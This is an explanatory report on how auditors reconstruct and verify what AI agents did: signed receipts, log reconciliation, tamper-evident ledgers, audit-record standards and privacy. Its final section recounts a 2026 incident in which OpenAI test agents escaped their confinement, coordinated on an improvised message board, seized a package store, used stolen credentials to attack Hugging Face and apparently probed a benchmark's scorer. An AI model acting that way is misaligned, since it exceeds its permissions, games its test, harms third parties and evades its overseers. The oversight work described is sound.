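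A bank confirmation usually covers a balance on one date or a few selected transactions, so it could leave out a forty-first payment unless the auditor asks for the full list. The bank can also confirm only what it did, not whether the finance manager had approved the payment.

### Receipts and their signers

Writing to the bank about every payment would be slow, so several researchers have proposed software that automatically produces a signed receipt for each action. The signature makes later changes to the receipt detectable, but the receipt's strength as evidence depends on who held the signing key.

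In some designs, the agent's own runtime signs a receipt for each tool call. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a runtime that records each call's tool, time and duration, hashes of its input and output, the number of results and some facts from the output. The runtime adds an HMAC, a hash computed with a secret key. The model doesn't have the key, so it can't forge a valid receipt for a call that never ran. In a benchmark of 1,800 constructed responses, the system caught 94.2% of references to invented calls.

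Basu's receipts can expose a model's false report, but the operator has the key and could sign any receipt, including a false one. Basu also acknowledges that a receipt is valid even if the tool returned wrong data. The published formula leaves the number of results and the extracted facts out of the HMAC, although the paper claims that changing the number would invalidate the signature.

In *Verifiability-First Agents*, Gupta (2025) uses a separate local service to sign a similar receipt and concludes that the agent "cannot deny performing the action". The signature makes it hard to blame a faulty memory or an edited log. But the service runs on the operator's side, so the receipt is the operator's statement about its own agent. It contains a hash of the tool's answer, which doesn't show that the action took effect. In Gupta's tests, the sequence of actions could be perfectly reconstructed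 from receipts in 85% of runs.

An agent can also cite a genuine receipt for the wrong claim, for example by offering the receipt for the haulier's payment as proof that it paid the timber merchant. In *Actions with Receipts*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) detect such swaps by hashing the claim, its source and the sequence of events together into a joint receipt. When they attached claims to the wrong evidence, the joint receipt detected 99% of the swaps, compared with 18% for a system that stored citations and the sequence of events separately. They acknowledge that they trust the software that records the run. They check separately for tampering and for whether the evidence supports the claim. Their simple word-matching test for support accepted all 16 claims they had written to fool it.

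A proxy between the agent and its tools can sign instead. *Epistemic Guard*, a design by Maxwell (2026), keeps the signing key in a separate process and sorts every call into one of four outcomes:

| What the proxy observed | "Executed" | "OK" |
|---|---|---|
| The tool returned a normal result | Yes | Yes |
| The tool ran and returned an error | Yes | No |
| The tool's server rejected the call before running it | No | No |
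| The server crashed before it answered | Yes | No |

A server crash is difficult to audit because the server may or may not have sent the payment order before it failed. The status "executed" is then a cautious assumption, and "not OK" doesn't mean that no money moved. The auditor has to treat the payment as unresolved until she has seen the bank's ledger.

Maxwell tested the proxy on 40 calls, ten for each outcome, and it classified all of them correctly. The proxy can check only traffic that passes through it, so an agent with another route to the network can bypass it. Maxwell also concedes that if a server reports a false result, the receipt will be false but still have a valid signature. In this version, the tool's server runs on the same machine as the proxy. If the furniture maker wrote the program that connects to the bank, the receipt records what that program returned, which may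 differ from what the bank did.

The receiving system is in a better position to sign, because it holds the record of the effect. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes a protocol called Sello that works this way and compares the service's role to that of a notary. The signers differ as follows:

| Signer | What a valid receipt shows | Who could produce a false one |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's runtime, as in Basu and Gupta | The operator's software recorded this call and this response | The operator |
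| A proxy, as in Maxwell | The proxy recorded this call and this response | Whoever runs the proxy, or a tool's server that lies |
| The receiving system, as in Figuera | The service states that it handled this request and how | The service |

### How Sello works

Sello is meant for owners who don't control the machines on which their agent runs. Suppose the furniture maker rents its accounts agent from a software company. The furniture maker is then the owner and the software company the operator. The owner generates a pair of keys for encryption, keeps the private one, and has the public one written into the agent's signed access token. If the bank took part, a payment would go like this:

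1. The agent sends the order with its token, and the bank checks the token's signature.
2. The bank carries out the order or refuses it.
3. The bank writes a receipt with an identifier for the agent, the type of action, a hash of the order, a hash of the response, the result (success, error or denied) and the time.
4. It encrypts the receipt with the owner's public key, which it takes from the token. The agent can't substitute another key, because that would invalidate the token.
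5. It attaches a hash of the token and the address of a public log, and signs the whole package with its own private key.
6. It submits the package to the log, which returns a proof that the package is now an entry.

The log is a Merkle log, a list that its operator can only add to. The operator hashes every entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, repeating until a single hash, the root, remains. To prove that an entry is in the log, the operator supplies the neighbouring hashes needed to compute the root from the entry, about twenty in a log of a million entries. As in a hash chain, changing an old entry changes the final hash. Outside parties called witnesses sign each root, so the operator can't quietly replace it.

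To reconstruct what the agent did, the owner hashes a copy of the token and searches the logs for all entries with that hash. She checks that each entry came from the log listed in it, that the proof leads to a root the witnesses signed, and that the signature matches the bank's key in a public registry. She then decrypts the receipt. It contains only a hash of the order, so she needs the order itself to see the account and the amount.

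Someone who steals the bank's signing key can forge receipts and date them before the theft. Sello therefore relies on when the log added each receipt, and rejects any added after the bank revoked the key. Forged receipts added between the theft and the revocation still pass.

The complete package is 467 bytes. On an ordinary laptop, a service took about 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt, and an owner took about 0.28 milliseconds to check one. Figuera measured these times with a simulated log inside the same program, so they don't include the delay of sending the receipt to a real log.

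If the bank issues a receipt with the result "success" when it accepts a payment order, the receipt doesn't cover a rejection two hours later. To cover the final outcome, the bank would have to issue another receipt at settlement, which the protocol as published doesn't require.

Figuera admits several limits. If the agent calls no participating service, there are no receipts, and the owner can't tell whether the agent was idle or acted elsewhere. A service that colludes with the operator can sign a false receipt. That risk is greatest when the operator runs the "service" itself, as many operators do with their tool servers. Figuera suggests comparing receipts from several services involved in the same action, but doesn't work out the details.

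A search of the log may also omit receipts. The proofs show that each returned receipt is in the log, but not that the log's operator returned all of them. If the operator returns ten out of twenty, all ten still pass every check. The owner could download the whole log and search it herself, use several logs, or require a signed statement that the results are complete. Sello's first version does not guarantee that results are complete.

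Encryption protects the owner's privacy, but it also makes the owner harder to audit. A tax inspector with a copy of the token could find and count the furniture maker's receipts in the log, but would need the furniture maker's private key to read them. Figuera suggests encrypting each receipt to a regulator's key as well, though nobody has built this.

The largest obstacle is that no service uses Sello, according to Figuera's 2026 assessment. Figuera sees no reason at present for a service to issue receipts without a legal duty or a commercial reward. Figuera also runs the Sello project, which is a reason to read the paper's comparison with rival systems carefully. The comparison rates Sello as fully meeting all four chosen properties and lists no rival as having receipts signed by the receiving system. But the paper also describes how one rival, Signet, has the tool's server sign receipts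 with its own key.

### Exchanging an order for a receipt

A receipt signed by the bank provides non-repudiation of receipt, which means the bank can't credibly deny having received the order. Likewise, the furniture maker can't credibly deny having sent an order that it signed. Each side would like the other's signature before giving its own. The furniture maker risks sending a signed order and never getting a receipt, while a bank that signs first has acknowledged an order it might never get.

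An exchange is fair if, whenever it ends, either both sides have their evidence or neither does. No fixed sequence of messages between the two sides can guarantee this. Each message adds only to its recipient's evidence, so one side must complete its evidence first, and it can then stop replying. The two sides can reduce this advantage by exchanging their signatures in many small pieces, but they can't remove it.

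A third party that both sides trust solves the problem. Under a protocol that Jianying Zhou and Dieter Gollmann published in 1996, the furniture maker first sends the bank the encrypted order, with a signature. The bank returns a signed receipt for the encrypted order, which it can't yet read. The furniture maker then gives the decryption key to the third party, which makes it available to both sides with a signed statement that it has done so. The bank's receipt counts as evidence only together with that statement, so the furniture maker can't complete its evidence without giving the bank access to the order. The third party never sees the order itself. Later protocols involve the third party only when one side stops cooperating.

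Sello doesn't provide this kind of fairness. The bank has the order before it writes the receipt, and the log stores only what services submit, so a bank that wants to leave no record can submit nothing. Figuera's idea of paying services only if they issue receipts would give them a reason to cooperate. For the timber invoice, the merchant's bank can partly act as the third party. It has its own record of the incoming 4,800 euros, and an auditor who obtains it can show that the payment went through even if the furniture maker's bank never signs a receipt.

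## Comparing the records to find missing or invented actions

The September claim covers every payment the accounts agent sent, so besides checking the payments she knows about, the auditor has to look for any that one of the records leaves out. She does this by reconciliation, which means matching two separately written records in both directions. A payment that appears only in the bank's list may have been omitted from the harness's log, and one that appears only in the log may have been invented. Zhao makes this two-way comparison part of the minimum evidence for a claim that an operator logs every external action, and the second record has to come from a point that every relevant action must reach.

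### How to reconcile the records

For the September claim, the auditor would take these steps:

1. Fix the scope and the period, and decide whose clock counts. The claim covers payments the accounts agent sent through the bank's interface from 1 to 30 September, and the time when the bank received each order is a sensible choice.
2. Obtain each record from its writer. The harness's log comes from the furniture maker, the grant log from whoever runs the authorisation server, and the request log and ledger from the bank. Ask each of them whether any part of the period is missing.
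3. Put all entries into one format, with times in UTC, amounts in cents and account numbers without spaces, and keep the originals. Then compute a hash of each entry's effect-setting arguments.
4. Match entries that share a correlation identifier, and compare their argument hashes.
5. Match the remaining entries by argument hash, provided their times are close enough.
6. List the entries left over in each record.
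7. Give every item a verdict, and only then decide the claim.

A shared identifier is not enough in step 4, because the harness writes the identifier into the request and the bank copies it. An order for 48,000 euros could carry the identifier of an approved order for 4,800 euros.

| What the auditor finds | Possible explanations | Verdict on the item |
|---|---|---|
| Log, grant and bank agree | The agent made an approved payment | Complies |
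| Log and bank agree, but a complete grant log has no matching grant | Nobody approved the payment through the server | Breach |
| Same identifier, different arguments | A fault in the harness, or a false entry | Depends on whether a grant covers the bank's version |
| Payment at the bank, no entry in the log | The harness omitted it, the agent used another route, or someone else used the credential | Undecidable until another record shows who sent it |
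| Entry in the log, no payment at the bank | The bank rejected the order, the order never arrived, or the harness invented it | No payment to judge, if the bank's list is complete |
| Grant, but no payment | The agent never used the approval | No breach |

A log entry for a payment that never happened doesn't break the payments policy, but it would contradict a separate claim that the log is accurate.

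### Clocks, duplicates and missing identifiers

Two computers' clocks rarely agree exactly. The auditor can measure the difference using pairs of entries that share an identifier. If the bank's time is three to five seconds later in thirty-eight pairs, a ten-second window is wide enough to match the two payments without identifiers. If the difference jumps to two minutes for one afternoon, she should ask whether somebody reset a clock or wrote the entries afterwards.

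Clock differences can also make the same payment appear under different months in the two records. An order that leaves the harness at 23:59:58 on 30 September may reach the bank on 1 October, so the auditor should request an extra day or two of entries at each end of the month. She has to request grants from further back, since the manager may have approved a September payment in August.

Since retries can leave several orders with one idempotency key, the auditor should group orders by key before she counts them. She should then match each entry to at most one entry in the other record. If the bank paid 4,800 euros twice but the log contains one such payment, a program that only checks whether each bank payment has a match in the log will match both to the same log entry and report no difference.

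If an identifier is missing, the auditor can match records by their arguments and time when there is only one candidate, and note that the match is weaker. With several candidates, she may be unable to pair the records, but she can still settle some claims by counting them. For example, if the agent made two identical payments within a minute, and the complete grant log contains a single grant that covers either payment but allows only one, she can reject the claim that both were authorised without knowing which one was not.

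### An audit of four emails

Zhao works through such a comparison using records invented for teaching, in which a firm's agent reads one folder, summarises it and emails documents. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". Zhao narrows this to a claim about emails with attachments that the agent sent to external addresses in March 2026, under version 3 of a policy called P-7. The policy requires a signed-in person to approve a grant containing the recipient and the attachment's hash before the agent sends the email. One grant may list several documents for one recipient.

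At first the auditor has only the agent's configuration. It includes an approval step and allows emails to any domain, although the task involves only one outside lawyer. The auditor cannot yet tell whether the claim about March is true.

The auditor then receives three records. The operator supplies the agent's log, which has signatures and a hash chain but no checkpoint held outside the firm. The identity team exports the authorisation server's grant log, and the IT department exports the delivery log of the mail gateway, which every external email must pass through. The gateway computes each attachment's hash itself, so the auditor can check the agent's entry against a value the agent did not supply.

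| Email | Agent's log | Grant log | Mail gateway | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | Recipient, attachment hash and grant g-5531 | A user approved g-5531 for the same recipient and hash | Delivered, with the same recipient and hash | Met the policy |
| tx-23 | Recipient, attachment hash and a click in the chat window, but no grant | Complete, with no grant that covers the email | Delivered, with the same hash | Broke the policy |
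| tx-31 | No grant and no correlation identifier | Entries for that hour lost | Delivered | Undecidable |
| Fourth email | No entry | No matching grant | Delivered from the agent's account | Undecidable |

Three separately written records support the finding on tx-19. The agent's entry links tx-23 to the agent. Because a click does not grant authorisation, this one email contradicts the claim about the whole month.

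That finding holds only if the grant log is complete for the whole period when someone could have issued a grant for tx-23, not just for the minute when the agent sent tx-23. The firm lost an hour of grant entries around tx-31 in a storage migration. If a grant for tx-23 could have been among the lost entries, tx-23 would be undecidable too.

For tx-31, the auditor can report the lost log as a record-keeping failure but not as a breach. Because the identifier is also missing, the auditor would have to match the agent's entry to the gateway's by recipient and attachment hash.

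The gateway's log shows four emails with attachments from the agent's account, but the agent's log shows only three, even though it passes every signature and hash check. The auditor finds the fourth email only by checking the gateway's log against the agent's as well as the reverse. The agent may have sent it by an unlogged route, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The claim covers only the agent's emails, so the auditor cannot yet count the fourth email's missing grant as a breach. If the gateway had recorded which program submitted the email, the auditor could have determined who sent it.

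Zhao's worksheet lists four repairs for the firm: logging an identifier with every email, having the gateway record the sending program, depositing checkpoints with an outside party, and having the gateway check the grant before it delivers anything. The last could have stopped tx-23, but the others would only have improved the evidence.

### Why one breach outweighs many compliant actions

Under Zhao's Proposition 1, a single action is enough to contradict a claim like the one about March when the policy requires a grant for every action within the claim's scope, the records show such an action, and the grant log is complete for the relevant period and contains no grant that covers it.

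The proof considers every history that could have produced these records. Under the assumptions of Zhao's model, the action occurred in all of them. A complete grant log would contain any grant that covered the action, so no such grant existed in any of these histories. The claim is therefore false whatever the missing records contained. Recovering the lost hour of records would settle tx-31 but would not change this result.

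Support is harder to establish because the auditor has to rule out emails she has never seen. Corollary 1 extends the argument about the unlogged forty-first payment to audits that also use independent records. If someone can add an unapproved action to every history without changing the independent records that the auditor reads, a sound rule can never return "supported".

For the March claim, the added email would have to leave the firm without passing the gateway. Matching every delivery in the gateway's log to a grant supports the claim only if email can't leave the firm any other way. Zhao notes that meeting the corollary's condition is necessary for support but doesn't guarantee it.

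The broader the claim, the harder this condition is to meet. The September claim covers payments through one bank's interface, and the bank can hardly move money without an entry in its own ledger. If the furniture maker claimed that its agent made no unapproved payments anywhere, the auditor would need the records of every bank, card and payment service the agent could have reached.

### A ledger kept outside the harness

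In the email case the second record already existed, because a firm needs a mail gateway anyway. Dai and colleagues built a second record for coding agents and measured how well a mechanical comparison of the records works. Their ledger has two sources. A proxy between the harness and the model stores every request and reply. Monitoring software logs every process that starts in the agent's environment, with its exit code (the number a program returns when it ends to show whether it failed), and every file that changes there.

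A separate process writes the ledger, links its rows in a hash chain and gets a timestamp for the latest row from a public service. Another small program copies the harness's own record as the harness writes it, so later edits to that file also show up.

The comparison splits the harness's record into units, each a piece of text from the agent, the arguments of one tool call, or one tool's output. One check looks up every ledger unit in the record, and any that are missing are omissions. The reverse check looks up every record unit in the ledger, and any that are missing are inventions or changed text. Each record format needs a rule of 15 to 26 lines for splitting the file and a short list of exemptions for text that a harness legitimately writes itself, such as an error message.

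The researchers ran the checks on the 115 altered records that their readers had judged, and on similarly altered records from further runs:

| Records | Altered records found | Unaltered records flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Main runs, used to write the rules | 98 of 115 | Not measured |
| Held-out runs, five formats | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115, or 1 after further exemptions |
| GPT-5.5 runs, three harnesses, rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
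| Two further harnesses, same fixed rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The false-alarm figure for the held-out runs is hard to interpret because Dai and colleagues wrote some of the exemptions after reading those records. Most of the 37 false alarms occurred because a run's last tool output never goes back to the model, so the proxy never records it. The GPT-5.5 runs are better evidence, since the researchers finalised every rule and exemption before the first run. The checks reported omissions in 15 of those 84 unaltered records, but these were tool calls that SWE-agent had actually dropped.

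A check that never raises a false alarm may be too lenient. To rule this out, the researchers compared 199 unaltered records with the ledger of a different run, and the check flagged every one.

The researchers also gave a language model the rules, the exemptions and the ledger, and asked it to add to each of 50 records an invention that the checks would miss. None of the model's own text passed. But in 35 cases it copied a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record, and every copy passed because the check tested only whether the ledger contained such a sentence. The researchers then allowed each ledger unit to match only once, as an auditor should do with payments. In a second round, the stricter check caught all 50 inventions, but it also flagged 2 of 21 honest records from one harness.

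A harness can also give the model false results. In 14 runs, Dai and colleagues inserted a program that changed a failed test result into a passed one before it reached either the model or the record. The proxy's half of the ledger therefore contained the same false result. The exit code of the test process revealed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide, and produced no false alarms in 14 runs without tampering. If the accounts harness told the model that the bank had accepted an order that it had rejected, a copy of the model's traffic would contain the same false statement, and the auditor would need the bank's records to find it.

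The ledger also can't be used to verify the prompts that the harness writes, and for the last tool output it records only the exit code of the process that produced it. The operator runs the ledger and could rewrite it. To check for changes, the researchers retrieved the model provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls in the GPT-5.5 runs, and each was identical to the ledger's copy. They checked only one provider, and there is no such outside copy when an operator runs its own model.

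These results also do not show how well the method would work for payments, because a payment takes effect at the bank and the ledger records only what happens on the agent's machine.

### Getting every action into a second record

Under Corollary 1, the routes around a gateway matter as much as its log. Dai and colleagues confined each GPT-5.5 run to a closed network whose only exit was the logging proxy, and no other outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs. The furniture maker could get a similar result by keeping the bank credential in the gateway and out of the harness. The auditor can test this by comparing the gateway's log with the bank's list of payments. If the bank made a payment for the agent that the gateway didn't log, there is another route.

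The gateway also has to read what it forwards. If the harness opens an encrypted connection straight through to the bank, the gateway can log the connection but not the account number or the amount.

Even if every order passes through the gateway, someone could later delete an entry from its log. HANSARD numbers the entries in each channel separately, such as tool calls or messages between agents, so a gap in the numbers would reveal the deletion once a later entry arrived. Until then, deleting the final entry would leave no gap, so the gateway should also send the auditor a closing number at the end of each month.

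Sequence numbers can reveal that a record is missing only if a recorder had already numbered it. An action taken through a channel without a recorder leaves no gap in any sequence, so Sardianos and colleagues speak of completeness for a channel, not for the whole system. They propose that the operator list all monitored channels, and all known unmonitored ones, in a signed profile before the agent starts work. An investigator could then distinguish evidence the operator never planned to collect from evidence that has gone missing. They haven't built the system, and they leave open whether anyone could afford it at full scale.

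In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) built a recorder that protects entries well but explicitly does not aim for completeness. Each entry covers one action, from the model's proposed call to the resulting effect, including any policy check, approval or delegation. The recorder hashes the entries into a chain, groups them into batches and publishes a hash for each batch on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls.

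In a test log of 10,000 entries, the full system detected every edit, deletion and reordering. A simple hash chain missed edits and deletions of the last entry, because no later entry contained its hash. Only the published hashes exposed an operator who kept two versions of the log for different readers.

These detection rates apply only to entries that reached the recorder. If an action bypasses the gateway, the recorder doesn't log it. If someone suppresses an action before the recorder adds it to the chain, the next entry links to the last recorded one, so the chain shows no gap. Auditors can detect a missing batch but not a missing action within a batch. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gateway on protected hardware that can prove which program is running, so that an outsider could check that nobody had switched the recording off. They leave this for future work.

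Recording each event took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes of storage. Publishing one hash for every 100 events would cost about $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost blockchain, at the assumed fees. For the furniture maker's forty payments a month, the time, storage and fees are negligible, so the difficult part is closing the other routes to the bank.

### The fields that a policy needs

A log can contain every payment and still be useless for a particular policy. Nian and colleagues distinguish five properties that a record needs before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict. Each can fail while the others hold, as the accounts agent shows:

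| Property | How it could fail for the timber payment |
|---|---|
| Action recoverability | The log contains the payment call but not its arguments |
| Lifecycle coverage | The log leaves out an earlier attempt that a policy check blocked |
| Policy checkability | The grant log has no field for the payee's account |
| Responsibility attribution | The log shows the subagent that paid, but not the agent that delegated the task |
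| Evidence integrity | Anyone in the IT department can edit the file |

Checking against the bank's list would not reveal the blocked attempt, because nothing reached the bank. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that changes the text of an email after a policy check blocks it, and gets approval on the second try. The mail gateway would show one approved email. To judge whether the agent was getting around the policy, an auditor needs the log of the check that blocked the first version.

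Nian and colleagues proved that compliance with a policy is undecidable when the logs lack certain fields. Before reading any entries, an auditor can list the fields that the policy needs, compare them with the log formats, and tell the operator which parts of the policy cannot be checked. The result covers only rules that a program can apply to fields. It does not cover a rule such as "Do not disclose anything that could identify a customer", because no list of fields would settle whether the agent had complied.

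Aegis, which records each call's full arguments, delayed calls by a median of 8.3 milliseconds. The delay was less than 14.7 milliseconds for 95% of calls and less than 23.1 for 99%. These times include a network round trip and a policy check, so they aren't comparable with the flight recorder's 48 microseconds. The group that developed Aegis overlaps with Nian and colleagues, who acknowledge that they have not carried out a complete audit of a deployed system.

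When there are no logs, an auditor may still be able to recover part of the history from the agents' text. Nian and colleagues describe a method that adds a hidden statistical signal to each agent's text, so that an auditor with the right keys can infer which agent wrote which part. In tests with four to six agents, the method correctly attributed 82% to 87% of tokens (words or parts of words). It might show which subagent drafted a payment instruction, but not whether the bank received it.

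### A common format for the records

The furniture maker, its authorisation server and its bank probably use different log formats, and they aren't required to keep one another's identifiers. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes a shared scheme. In one example, a user asks her agent for a cheap flight. Her agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and she ends up with a business-class ticket that she can't cancel. To claim a refund, she has to show which of the three agents departed from her request, but no single company's log covers the whole exchange.

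Under the proposal, the user's software logs the request and any approvals, each agent logs its actions and delegations, and each service logs what it did. Every message carries an identifier for the whole task and a reference to the preceding event. The bank's entry for the timber payment would refer to the agent's order, which would refer to the manager's approval. If an entry referred to an event that appears in no log, the auditor would know that a record was missing. This check would not reveal an unrecorded final action, because no later entry would refer to it.

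The draft also lets an agent keep its own store of audit records and exchange them with other agents over their existing connection. Kühlewind and Birkholz point out that this requires more trust in the agent's operator than an external store does. An auditor of the accounts agent should treat such a store as part of the furniture maker's own evidence.

A sample action record in the May version, *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026), lists the agent, the user, the service and the operation, but not the operation's arguments. With such records, an auditor could match a payment order by its identifier but not see whether the account had changed on the way. The sample is only an illustration, so a later specification could add the arguments. According to the May version, the scheme also doesn't help if a service refuses to record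 what happened or if all the parties collude.

The proposal is at an early stage. The September version is an individual draft with no formal standing in the IETF, and it expires on 11 March 2027 unless renewed. In May, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) requested an IETF meeting as a step towards forming a working group. The request lists a common data model for audit records as the only thing that would have to be entirely new.

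### Privacy and retention

The details an auditor uses to match records also reveal a lot about people and businesses. A prompt may contain a customer's medical history, and a year of payment records would show a competitor all the furniture maker's suppliers and prices. Zhao advises keeping only the fields the decision rule needs in the second record. For the September claim, the gateway could store the account, amount, time, grant identifier and key thumbprint, and leave out the invoice and the conversation with the model.

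Another option, which Kuehlewind and Birkholz recommend for shared logs, is to store hashes instead of content. A plain hash gives little protection when there are few possible values. Anyone who knows the account numbers of the furniture maker's twenty suppliers can hash each one and see which matches, unless whoever writes the entry adds a secret random value before hashing. Even with that protection, the entry reveals that something happened at a certain time.

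Correlation identifiers also reduce privacy. If one identifier accompanies a task through five services, those services can combine their records and follow the user's activity. The identifier can also show an outside company roughly how large a task is and who took part earlier. Kuehlewind and Birkholz suggest using a different identifier for each service, or replacing it at the company's boundary with a meaningless one that only the originating company can translate. The auditor then needs the translation table, and if the company loses it, she has to match the records by arguments and time instead.

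Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event under its own key. An operator can give an auditor the keys to three events out of a thousand, and she can't use them to derive the other keys. The event keys are computed from a batch key, so anyone who obtains it, for instance by court order, can read every event in the batch. The operator can make old events unreadable by destroying both their keys and the batch key. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that destroying keys satisfies the deletion rules in European data protection law.

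Article 26(6) of the AI Act requires the logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. Sardianos and colleagues consider this short, because intruders can go unnoticed for a long time and lawsuits take even longer. They propose keeping the hashes for years and the content for a shorter period. However, an auditor can only use a hash to check a copy that somebody still has. If the furniture maker deletes its September grant log in April and the timber merchant disputes a payment in May, the stored hash will show that the log existed but not which account the manager approved. Unless the bank kept the token with those details, the auditor must give the same verdict as for the hour of grants lost in the storage migration.

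## How real agent incidents were reconstructed

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had records of thousands of hostile actions by an AI agent. Unlike the furniture maker's auditor, it did not know who was running the agent.

The actions turned out to come from hundreds of agents at OpenAI. The company was testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can exploit software flaws, and had meant to keep them off the public internet. Hugging Face, whose systems received the actions, and OpenAI, which operated the agents, have since each published an account. Three outside researchers have also examined some of OpenAI's records.

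### How the two companies found the connection

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model sorted the company's security alerts, and a combination of alerts revealed the compromise. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a post on noze's company blog, summarises the longer account that Hugging Face released on 27 July. It says several security systems raised alerts during the attack, but nobody connected them in time to stop it early.

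The two companies' accounts give these dates:

| Time in July 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 July, 02:28 | First action that Hugging Face later recovered |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server first returns internal data to an agent |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recovered action, after Hugging Face cut off access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected its data |
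| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems |
| 20 July | The companies compare findings, and OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably involved |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces this publicly |

Hugging Face had little chance of identifying the operator from its own logs. The agents had used credentials belonging to Hugging Face's users, so the credentials did not identify the sender, as with the bank's shared account. The agents had also worked from a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) rented by a customer of the cloud company Modal. In its notice of 16 July, Hugging Face said it did not know which model was behind the attack.

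OpenAI could have identified the agents, but did not yet know that they had attacked anyone. The alert on 19 July concerned activity inside OpenAI. While investigating it, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at another company. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts this exchange from OpenAI's conference talk about the incident.

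Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account in its own investigation. The matching credentials alone would have been weaker evidence, because the agents had found some of their credentials on the public internet, where another attacker could have found them too. OpenAI says that the credentials made a connection possible and that the server name and the account supported it. The companies made the link four days after the disclosure and a week after the last recovered action, and each needed information from the other to do so.

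An internal OpenAI team had already noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission in late May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the internal store that supplied their software packages. OpenAI replaced the store and resumed the cyber tests on 7 July.

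The delay was therefore partly a failure to act on existing records. OpenAI says that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI made it after it knew what to look for.

### What Hugging Face recovered

On 16 July, Hugging Face described its evidence as the "full attacker action log", with more than 17,000 events, but the later timeline is more cautious. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the timeline's summary, which gives about 17,600 actions that the company was "able to recover". They came from "some of the agent logs" on the rented sandbox, which Hugging Face retrieved while stopping the intrusion. The figure is therefore a minimum, and nobody has published the total.

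These logs were not independent of the agents, which had administrator rights on the sandbox and could have changed or deleted entries there. Hugging Face matched the entries to logs from its own servers and programming interface, which makes the matched actions much more credible. Commands that never reached Hugging Face's systems could not have been checked this way.

Much of the recovered material was also encrypted. noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that Hugging Face could recover from them once it had reproduced the agents' key. Relying on that search would have meant underestimating how many passwords and tokens needed replacing.

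Hugging Face first tried to analyse the actions with commercial language models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own computers. Hugging Face says this let it finish in hours work that would normally take days. An auditor should check a model's conclusions against the original log entries, because the model may have misread them.

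Hugging Face's records are the best evidence of what the actions achieved. The company concluded from them that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected to ExploitGym or a similar benchmark, and no other customer content. According to noze, the company ruled out bulk copying of one internal database by using network flow logs, which record how much data moved between machines. With such logs, it is much easier to rule out a large transfer than a small one that looks like normal traffic.

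The two companies' accounts of one action also show why an audit needs more than the present state of a system. OpenAI describes an agent that changed a private code repository, opened a draft proposal to merge the change and triggered an automatic run of the repository's checks. The proposal was later closed without a merge and its branch deleted. According to noze's summary, Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits or branches. Both accounts can be true if the review described what remained afterwards. An auditor who looked only at the repository's state in August would have missed that the change had existed and had caused code to run.

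### What OpenAI's records added

Hugging Face's timeline refers to "the agent", but OpenAI's records showed that there were many agents. They ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and one built for internal research, and the research model carried out most of the activity. An outside observer would have found it hard to tell the agents apart because they shared one sandbox and one set of stolen credentials.

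The count of agents comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI. Their evidence was about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and a copy of a message board that the agents had improvised in OpenAI's package store. Roughly 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

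To tie actions to particular agents, the researchers traced messages on the board back to the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read them. To estimate how complete the transcripts were, they drew 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of it. The figures differ because many transcripts lacked some of their agent's actions.

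The findings also depended on which transcripts OpenAI supplied. It first provided about 285, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. The researchers could not tell from these what share of the agents joined the attack, because agents that stayed out were less likely to be included. After the researchers raised questions about the data, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board, whether or not they had attacked anyone. The researchers say they significantly expanded and revised their findings as a result.

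The motive for the attack is still disputed, even though researchers had access to the agents' reasoning. Hugging Face believed that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, since many had already decided that their tasks were impossible. OpenAI still describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues have more detailed evidence, but their explanation depends on what the models wrote about their own motives.

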